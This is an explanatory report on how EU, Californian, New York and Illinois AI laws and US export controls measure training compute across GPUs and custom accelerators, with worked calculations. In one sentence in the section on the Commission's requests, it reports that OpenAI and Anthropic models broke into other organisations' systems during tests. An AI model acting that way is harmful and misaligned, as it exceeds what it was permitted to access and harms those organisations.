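These texts do not set compute thresholds by counting GPUs of particular families. SB 53 does not contain the word "GPU". Its only passage on hardware concerns CalCompute, a proposed public cloud cluster, and imposes nothing on private developers. The New York and Illinois definitions refer to operations but to no other item on a chip's specification sheet. Nvidia's products come up in the debate through units such as the H100-equivalent, and the law uses chip specifications in export controls, which are separate rules.

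Earlier American bills came closer to making the thresholds depend on the chip, because they considered cost as well as the number of operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers were to calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. The original RAISE bill from the New York State Senate also valued compute at average published cloud prices.

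Two models trained with the same number of operations can fall on opposite sides of a cost threshold if their developers use different chips. Suppose each developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, at illustrative prices of $1 million per 10²⁴ operations on one developer's chips and $750,000 on the other's. The first run costs $120 million and the second $90 million, so a $100 million threshold based on those prices would cover only the first. Using a market-wide average price would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how to average the prices of TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs, which differ in speed.

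SB 53 has no such test, and New York dropped its own when it amended the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on annual revenue of more than $500 million. California and Illinois use the same revenue figure to decide which developers have heavier duties. A developer's revenue does not depend on which chips it uses, so it cannot avoid this part of the law by using custom accelerators either.

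Changes in hardware could still affect the thresholds through future amendments. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary, and lists increased hardware efficiency among the developments that may justify a change. If chips became so efficient that many ordinary models passed 10²⁵ operations, the Commission could raise the threshold for everyone. It would not need to set a separate threshold for each chip.

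A US executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models sets no compute figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. That decision could influence California's definition of a frontier model, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Any figure the director sets may not count as federal law or regulation, but the department must also consider thresholds in federal guidance.

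The chip does affect how quickly a developer reaches a threshold. At equal utilisation, one Ironwood performs as many operations per second as about three and a half Trainium2 chips. Shorter number formats also let a developer reach a threshold sooner. The export-control measure TPP weights each operation by its bit length, but none of the four laws does, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. If utilisation stayed at 40%, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would cut the time a full Ironwood pod needs for 10²⁶ operations from about four and a half months to a little over two.

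### Integer and floating-point operations

An integer is a whole number. A floating-point number has a scale attached, which lets a chip represent very large and very small values with the same few bits. Integer circuits can be smaller and use less energy, so developers often convert a finished model's parameters to integers before serving it to users. They multiply each parameter by a scale factor, round the result and correct for the scale later. Integers work less well in training, where many adjustments to the parameters are so small that rounding can erase them, so developers have mostly trained with floating-point numbers, even when using only 8 bits per number.

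Models can be trained with integers, though, and the clearest example comes from a custom accelerator. In 2023, Google used its TPU v5e to train a GPT-3-sized model for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, with a mix of 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers. The v6e, the main TPU in Epoch AI's estimate of Google's 2025 purchases, also does its fastest arithmetic on 8-bit integers. Ironwood's 8-bit mode uses floating-point numbers instead.

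The benchmark covers only a small part of a full training run, so Google's entry used far less compute than any legal threshold. No frontier model is publicly known to have been left out of the EU's count because its developer trained it with integers. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, since developers seldom publish the number formats they use for their largest models.

If training a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 60% of them are on integers, only the other 0.6 × 10²⁵ count under a literal reading of the AI Act. That is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply. California's law counts all the operations, but the total is still far below its threshold of 10²⁶. A model above California's threshold could stay under the EU's only if more than 90% of its operations were on integers.

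To reach such a share, a developer would have to use integers for nearly all of the main multiplications. Training involves three steps for each layer of the model, which take roughly equal numbers of operations: passing data forward, tracing the error back to the previous layer, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters. If the developer keeps one of these steps in floating-point to preserve accuracy, about a third of the total still counts in the EU, so any model above roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the threshold.

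The literal reading may also be wrong. Article 3(67) refers to operations "involving" floating-point numbers and describes such numbers as integers scaled by an exponent. In integer training, the chip multiplies integers while the software keeps a scale factor for them, and the results are usually converted back to floating-point form before the next step. The Commission could argue that the whole procedure involves floating-point numbers. A developer could reply that the multiplications do not, and that Article 51 would otherwise have no reason to specify floating-point operations. The developer's reading fits the words better, but no court has ruled on the question, and relying on that reading to skip a notification would be risky.

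Even if the developer won that argument, the Commission could still designate the model. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, allows it to consider training compute as indicated by the cost, duration or energy consumption of the run, and these measures work for any number format. One of the Commission's formulas for estimating compute also gives the same result for any format, because it starts from the model's parameters and data.

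California's wording covers integer as well as floating-point operations, but it may not cover some experimental chips that calculate with analogue signals, such as electric currents, because it is debatable whether they perform either kind of operation. New York's original bill would have covered these chips more easily, because it counted "computational operations" and mentioned integer and floating-point operations only as examples. The amended act uses California's closed list. This change doesn't affect today's TPUs and Trainium chips, which are digital.

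### Which authorities receive a compute figure

The three state laws use compute to decide whom they cover but do not require anyone to report the amount, whereas the EU requires a notice.

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition is met, in practice an estimate of the compute. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including the computational resources used in training (Annex XI), and give it to the Commission on request. Some open-source providers are exempt from this documentation duty, unless their models pose systemic risk.

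Neither provision depends on the make of chip. A developer that rents TPUs from Google has to notify the Commission itself.

In the transparency reports and risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires, developers do not have to give a compute figure or state which chips they used. The transparency reports contain a model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

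A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that its model is below 10²⁶ operations and publish nothing, leaving the state with no figure to check. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to show that the law applied. SB 53 gives the state no specific power to demand training records before such a case. Its new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster, and knows the operation count best, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

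The California Legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer meets the definitions, and must aim for definitions that make this possible. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and let developers find out early whether the law covers them. An operation count works well for finding out early, but outsiders can hardly check it without knowing the chips, hours and utilisation.

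New York and Illinois could start collecting compute figures without a new statute. In New York, large developers must file a statement of their identity, addresses, main owners and contacts with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider further reporting rules that promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report the total number of operations and the chips that performed them would fit those words, although a developer might object that it went beyond the statute's purpose. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its statement.

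Illinois requires a similar statement every year and lets its emergency management agency decide what the form contains. Its auditors must get access to all materials they reasonably need, but they assess whether a large frontier developer complies with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The act does not tell them to recalculate training compute, and a developer that claims to have no model above the threshold doesn't have to hire an auditor. The audits are more likely to be useful when a developer reports one frontier model and an auditor finds another.

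McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states' threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110. The states did not adopt the order's reporting system, which required developers to report planned as well as current training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

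### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had changed other parts of the Act, including by postponing duties for high-risk AI systems. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

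Article 91, the provision that matters most for compute, allows the Commission to demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. Fines for breaches such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

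The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August. Some concerned the safety and security of models, including external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the rest concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety requests went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

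Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission used that figure for all recipients together, which fits Virkkunen's breakdown better.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The requests are not public, so they could include one, but the announced subjects suggest that the Commission had other priorities. The Commission sent the requests after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The most advanced developers are also unlikely to dispute that training their largest models took more than 10²⁵ operations.

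A dispute is more likely over a model near the threshold, or one whose developer has never notified the Commission. In those cases, Article 91 would let the Commission ask the developer how many chips it used, what kind they were, how long it used them and in which number format. A company that trained its model on rented TPUs would have to answer. But Article 91 applies to providers of models, so it gives the Commission no equally direct way to get records from a cloud company that only supplied the chips.

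## How is training compute added up when a model is trained on several kinds of chip?

A developer adds up the operations of every chip that helped to train the model, whoever made the chip. Converting chips and hours into operations is the hard part, because each kind of chip has its own rated speed and utilisation. A developer who averages these figures carelessly across different kinds of chip can misjudge whether the model crosses a threshold.

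An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate training compute for the EU's threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the only one on the Commission's download page. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model must explain how it estimated the compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

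The statutes in California, New York and Illinois set compute thresholds but give no formula for calculating compute. A developer can use the same arithmetic under these laws, but has no official margin of error to rely on.

### The Commission's two methods

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission's formula calculates training compute (C) by multiplying the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their rated speed in FLOP/s (H) and their average utilisation (U). The Commission describes this method as tracking GPU usage, but it defines N as the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula also works for TPUs and Trainium chips. In one of its examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 ×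 10²³ FLOP.

The architecture-based method starts from the model instead. Most language models are transformers, and in a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word). For such a model the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on any chip. The developer can calculate this without knowing the chips' rated speed, or even which chips it used.

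This formula can give badly wrong results for other designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only those should count, as Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both that threshold and the states'.

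Long texts also add operations that the formula leaves out, because a transformer compares the tokens of a text with one another. The effect is usually small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and spent about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. For this model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, according to the JRC study. The Commission restricts the formula to models whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets that condition, so developers can't use it to tell when long texts begin to matter.

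Providers may use any method, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. They should document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission's wording also seems to let them use one method for one part of the training and another for the rest. With either method, every operation counts the same, whatever its number format.

### A model trained on three kinds of chip

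Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days, then continues training it on 90,000 Trainium2 chips for 30 days. For the first 20 of those 30 days, 10,000 Ironwood TPUs run the model to produce practice answers for reinforcement learning. Software scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make good ones more likely.

The fleets, running times and utilisation figures in this example are invented, but the rated speeds are real. The H100 figure is the one the Commission uses, and the others come from AWS (Amazon's cloud division) and Google Cloud.

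| Chip | Number | Days | Number format | Rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20,000 | 60 | 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Trainium2 | 90,000 | 30 | 16-bit | 667 | 35% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ironwood TPU | 10,000 | 20 | 8-bit | 4,614 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 120,000 | | | | | 1.07 × 10²⁶ |

The H100s alone pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 days. The H100s and Trainium2 chips together reach only about 9.5 × 10²⁵ in the full 90 days, which is below the states' threshold of 10²⁶. With the TPUs included, the total passes that threshold on day 86.

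California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning, so the TPUs' work probably counts there too. This kind of reinforcement learning can't work without the answers the TPUs produced, although a developer could argue that the chips were only running the model.

Multiplying averages for the whole fleet can give the wrong total. The 120,000 chips have an average rated speed of about 1,050 trillion operations per second, an average running time of 34 days and an average utilisation of 34%. Multiplying these averages by the number of chips gives 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 18% too high. Separate averages don't account for the same chips having both a shorter running time and a lower utilisation. The TPUs make up 37% of the fleet's rated speed but performed only 11% of the operations, because they ran for less time and at a lower utilisation than the other chips.

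The Commission tells providers to average the chips' rated speeds, weighting each kind of chip by the number of units. This averaging doesn't distort the total, because the average multiplied by the number of chips equals the fleet's total rated speed. When the number of chips changes during training, providers should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

Utilisation is less clear, because the Commission asks for an average without giving the weights. During the 20 days when the Trainium2 chips and TPUs run together, their average utilisation is 33% if every chip has the same weight, but 26% if each is weighted by its rated speed. The 26% figure is correct, because an idle hour on a fast chip loses more operations than one on a slow chip. A developer who splits the training into periods but uses the 33% figure gets a total of 1.20 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still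 11% too high.

Both errors are smaller than the 30% the Commission allows, and calculating compute separately for each kind of chip, as in the table, avoids them. Separate calculation may become harder as clusters start to mix chips. Amazon's Trainium4, planned for late 2026 or early 2027, will support an Nvidia networking technology that lets one cluster combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A developer training a model on such a cluster would need separate utilisation figures for the two kinds of chip.

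### Why chips sold for inference can count

A chip's marketing doesn't settle whether its operations belong in the count. The TPUs in the example never adjusted any parameters, and Google presented Ironwood at its launch as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* reported. But Google's launch announcement also mentions training. When the chip became generally available, Google described it as built for large-scale training and complex reinforcement learning as well as for serving users, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025).

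Whether compute counts depends on what it is used for. According to the Commission, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data (text or other material that an AI model has generated) and the data is not publicly accessible, the forward passes that produced it count. This includes the compute for discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

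Suppose the developer in the example above keeps only one in ten of the TPUs' answers. If it counted only the answers it kept, the TPUs' contribution would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total to 9.7 × 10²⁵, just below the states' threshold.

Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go through reinforcement learning by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. By contrast, one of the later training steps for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute. In that step the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the figure excludes the compute used to generate them. The AI Act's threshold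 would not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which is not a general-purpose model, but language-model developers also use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the pre-training phase.

The rule could count compute from chips used for inference towards a training threshold. Microsoft's Maia 200 runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI plans to use its own Jalapeño chip for inference. If either company also used these chips to generate non-public training data, that compute would count towards the model trained on the data.

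It is harder to decide what to count when a developer trains a model on answers that an earlier model gave to paying users. The answers are synthetic and not public, so on a literal reading the compute spent on serving those users also counts. The Commission's annex does not discuss this case. A developer could object that it would have served those users anyway.

It can also be difficult to measure how much compute inference chips contribute to training. If a chip serves users and generates training data at the same time, its overall utilisation doesn't show how much of the work was for training. Erben and colleagues note that developers currently cannot measure a GPU's utilisation separately for each process running on it. Developers can instead estimate the compute from the number of tokens generated, since each token takes about two operations per parameter. For a dense model with 400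 billion parameters, the TPUs' 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 15 trillion tokens.

Even this doesn't help a developer that buys non-public training data generated by another company's secret model. The buyer knows how many tokens it received, but not how many the seller discarded, how large the model is or which chips it ran on.

### What developers may leave out

The Commission lists several uses of compute that providers need not count:

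- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- model evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory projects and failed data experiments
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
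- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

These exclusions cover much of what a developer's chips do, including the kind of experiments that used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

The exclusion for distillation can leave out much of the compute a model benefits from. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to generate non-public training data for a smaller model. The smaller model's total includes the forward passes that generated the data but not the parent's training compute, so the total could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

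Erben and colleagues would exclude more than the Commission does. They would count the compute used to generate data only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as the answers in reinforcement learning do. They would leave out compute for reusable synthetic data, even if the data is private, partly because auditors would struggle to tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act mentions synthetic data generation. In the worked example, both approaches include the TPUs' compute. If the TPUs had instead generated a reusable set of textbook-style exercises, only the Commission's approach would include it, and the total under Erben and colleagues' approach would be 9.5 × 10²⁵.

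### Wrong number formats and missing specifications

In the hardware-based formula, the rated speed multiplied by the utilisation gives the speed the chips achieved. A developer can therefore start from the wrong rated speed and still get the right total, as long as it measures utilisation against the same figure. Mistakes are more likely when the two numbers come from different sources, for example when an outsider combines a specification sheet's rated speed with the utilisation from another developer's training run.

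A shorter number format raises the rated speed more on some chips than on others. The table below gives dense speeds from Google Cloud, AWS and, for the last two chips, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*.

| Chip | 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit floating-point (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed divided by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 918 | 918 | 1.0 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 1.9 |
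| Ironwood TPU | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 3.8 |

The developer in the worked example trained with 16-bit numbers on its Trainium2 chips. If it used their 8-bit speed in the calculation and left the utilisation at 35%, those chips alone would appear to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The total would be 1.59 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 48% too high and outside the Commission's margin. With Trainium3, the same mistake would make the chips' contribution appear almost four times its true value.

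A rule of thumb that suits GPUs can be less accurate on custom chips. When processes with different number formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the rated speed for the shortest format, though they accept that this may overstate the total. If most of the work used 16-bit numbers, the result could be up to twice the true figure on a B200 GPU and up to 3.8 times the true figure on a Trainium3, a custom chip.

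Published tables also disagree about chip speeds. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* gives the v6e an 8-bit speed of 1,836 trillion operations per second, twice Google Cloud's figure. StorageReview probably combines integer and floating-point speeds in one row, and the v6e is probably faster at 8 bits than at 16 only with integers. The older v5p shows the same pattern. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* lists a pod of v5p chips at 8.22 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit integers and 4.11 with 16-bit floating-point numbers, while Google Cloud shows no gain from 8-bit floating-point.

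Using a chip's sparse speed can also overstate training compute, because sparse speeds assume that the chip can skip zeros, and ordinary training does not benefit from this. In its launch post, AWS gave the Trainium2 up to 1,300 trillion operations per second with dense 8-bit numbers and up to 5,200 trillion with sparse ones. The sparse figure is almost eight times the chip's dense 16-bit speed. AWS's technical documentation gives a sparse speed for a 16-chip machine that works out to only about 2,600 trillion per chip, about half the figure in the launch post.

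Companies that design chips for their own use sometimes publish no speed for a single chip. When Amazon announced the Trainium2, it said only that 100,000 of them would provide up to 65 exaFLOP/s of "low-precision" performance. AnandTech's *Amazon's Trainium2 AI Accelerator Features 96 GB of HBM, Quadruples Training Performance* divided that total by the number of chips and got about 650 trillion operations per second for each. This turned out to be within 3% of the chip's 16-bit speed, but anyone who took "low-precision" to mean 8-bit numbers would have underestimated the 8-bit speed by half.

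Missing chip specifications cause fewer problems for the developer. It can ask the chip's owner for them, or use the architecture-based method, which doesn't need them. Outsiders usually know neither the chip's rated speed nor the details of the model.

Very short number formats may tempt developers to count fewer operations. For models whose parameters take up only about one bit each, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the architecture-based formula could fall to as little as 0.16, because they calculate that the simpler arithmetic needs about 38 times less energy. But the AI Act's threshold is a number of operations, and the Commission gives each one the same weight. Under the lower coefficient, a model that would normally count as 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would count as about 4 × 10²⁴, below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the states' threshold. Counting the operations actually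 performed, which they also recommend, would be easier to defend.

### Utilisation

A chip's specification sheet lists its rated speed, but not how much of that speed a particular training run will achieve. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

Other sources give much higher figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% utilisation when running transformers, compared with 70% to 80% for GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures may be for favourable conditions, or SemiAnalysis may define utilisation differently. A full Ironwood pod training with 16-bit numbers would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 days at 40% utilisation and about six days at 90%. An outsider who assumed 90% for a run that achieved 40% would estimate more than twice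 its actual training compute.

The TPUs in the worked example have a low utilisation of 15% because they are used to generate answers. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. A developer who assumed that the TPUs ran at the H100s' 40% would put their contribution at 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁵.

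The developer also has to know which operations its utilisation figure includes. To save memory, software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. In the extreme case this repeats the whole forward pass, so the chip performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Commission allows providers to leave out the repeated work, but a counter on the chip would include it and give a total up to a third too high. Erben and colleagues avoid this error by using utilisation calculated from the number of tokens processed.

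In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. The JRC study therefore suggests that regulators accept averages instead of demanding a log for every chip. A developer using several kinds of chip would have to provide a separate set of averages for each kind, or the regulator would run into the problem described above.

### How closely the two methods agree

Both methods should give similar results if they start from correct information. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough details. The two estimates for a model differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were probably more than a factor of two apart. However, earlier work cited in the study found differences of at most a factor of two. The published average doesn't distinguish between models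 trained on GPUs and on custom chips, so it doesn't show whether the methods agree less well for custom chips.

Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both be within the Commission's 30% margin of the true value. If the larger estimate is at least about 1.9 times the smaller, at least one of them must be outside the margin.

The study proposes that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. This would be especially useful for a mixed fleet, because the architecture-based estimate doesn't depend on any chip's rated speed. In the worked example, the mistake with the Trainium2's number format would make the hardware-based estimate for those chips almost twice the architecture-based one, which would give the developer reason to look for an error. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and lets providers choose a single method.

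A regulator with both estimates would still need one number to compare with the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together) in the main text of the study, but the harmonic mean in the annex. The harmonic mean is always lower unless the estimates are equal. The two means are about 1% apart when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, and the gap grows as the estimates diverge. For estimates of 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.95 × 10²⁵, below it. Neither mean is necessarily closer to the truth than the better of the two estimates. If one estimate rests on a wrong specification, correcting it is better than averaging.

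The study generally favours the hardware-based method if regulators want only one. It is simple, counts the operations of any training technique and reveals little about the model. Those advantages are smaller for a developer with several kinds of chip, who needs a correct rated speed and utilisation for each.

The study would also exempt parts of the training from detailed tracking if together they took less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asked for them. It set this figure slightly above the typical error of the estimates. In the worked example, the TPUs account for 11% of the compute, so the developer could leave them out and report 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the full total is above 10²⁶. The Commission's annex contains no such exemption.

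## How do export and foundry rules decide whether a custom chip is covered?

US export controls cover a chip if its rated speed, or its speed relative to its size, is above a fixed limit. The custom accelerators that Google and Amazon use for training are well above it. The controls determine who needs a licence to ship a chip abroad and don't count training compute. They matter for compute thresholds because they require designers, foundries and packagers to state what a chip can do and, in some cases, who ordered it.

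### The formula

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods that may need an export licence, and entry 3A090 covers advanced chips. The wording described here comes from the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, published on 16 January 2025.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

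TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Chipmakers usually count a multiply-accumulate (a multiplication followed by an addition) as two operations in their specification sheets, so TPP is the rated speed multiplied by the bit length. For Nvidia's H100, 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. For Google's Ironwood (TPU v7), 4,614 × 8 gives about 36,900.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern chips, count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a cheap die from an older process. The entry uses the two measures to define two classes:

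| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100 and Ironwood are both in the stricter class, 3A090.a, on TPP alone. The density test also covers smaller chips that are powerful for their size. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of logic has a density of 6.7 and is in 3A090.a. If the same chip had 800 square millimetres of logic, its density would be 2.5 and it would be in neither class. Without this test, a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many small chips that each had a TPP below 4,800.

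The entry also settles some of the specification questions that make training compute hard to calculate. TPP uses the theoretical peak, so utilisation doesn't matter. It uses dense speeds and adds up all the processing units on the chip. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. Amazon's Trainium3, for example, has a TPP of about 10,700 with 16-bit numbers and 20,100 with 8-bit ones, so its official TPP is the 8-bit figure. Integer operations also count, whereas a literal reading of the EU's AI Act would exclude them.

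The bureau's instruction for finding a chip's theoretical peak suits merchant GPUs better than custom chips. The bureau assumes that the peak is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A company that builds a chip for itself may not publish that figure, and the Trainium2's was not published when the chip was announced. Such a chip still has a theoretical peak, but an outsider has to get it from the designer.

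### Chip types and data centres

A note to the entry lists the types of chip it covers, including graphics processing units, tensor processing units, neural processors, co-processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). Google's custom chips are therefore listed by type, and the ASIC category would cover most other custom chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also includes ASICs among the advanced chips that the controls concern.

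General-purpose central processors are not on the list, but they can still be covered, because the list only gives examples and the entry applies to any integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit. They usually fall below the entry's limits because they are slow at multiply-accumulate work. A central processor that performed 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have a TPP of 1,600, the level at which the density test begins. If designers keep adding matrix units to central processors, some will reach the limits and be covered.

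A chip's intended market matters only below a TPP of 4,800. A chip below that threshold is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, which exempts many gaming GPUs. At 4,800 or above, the entry covers gaming chips too, although an exporter may be able to use a licence exception. The exemption doesn't help custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs, because a chip designed for data centres doesn't qualify even if its maker never markets it for them.

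### Where product names return

The government considers chips by name when it decides which licences to grant, and Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case. Nvidia designed it for China after the bureau tightened the limits in October 2023, and the formula did not cover it because it met neither 3A090.b test. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370, just under the first test's minimum of 2,400. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the second test's minimum of 3.2.

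TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues against further sales and cites orders from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. By July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences.

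The government imposed that requirement by notifying individual companies, so Nvidia's notice wouldn't bind another company with a similar chip. A custom accelerator with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory could therefore be outside 3A090 until its designer received its own notice. None of Google's or Amazon's recent training chips is in that position, because their TPPs are all above 4,800.

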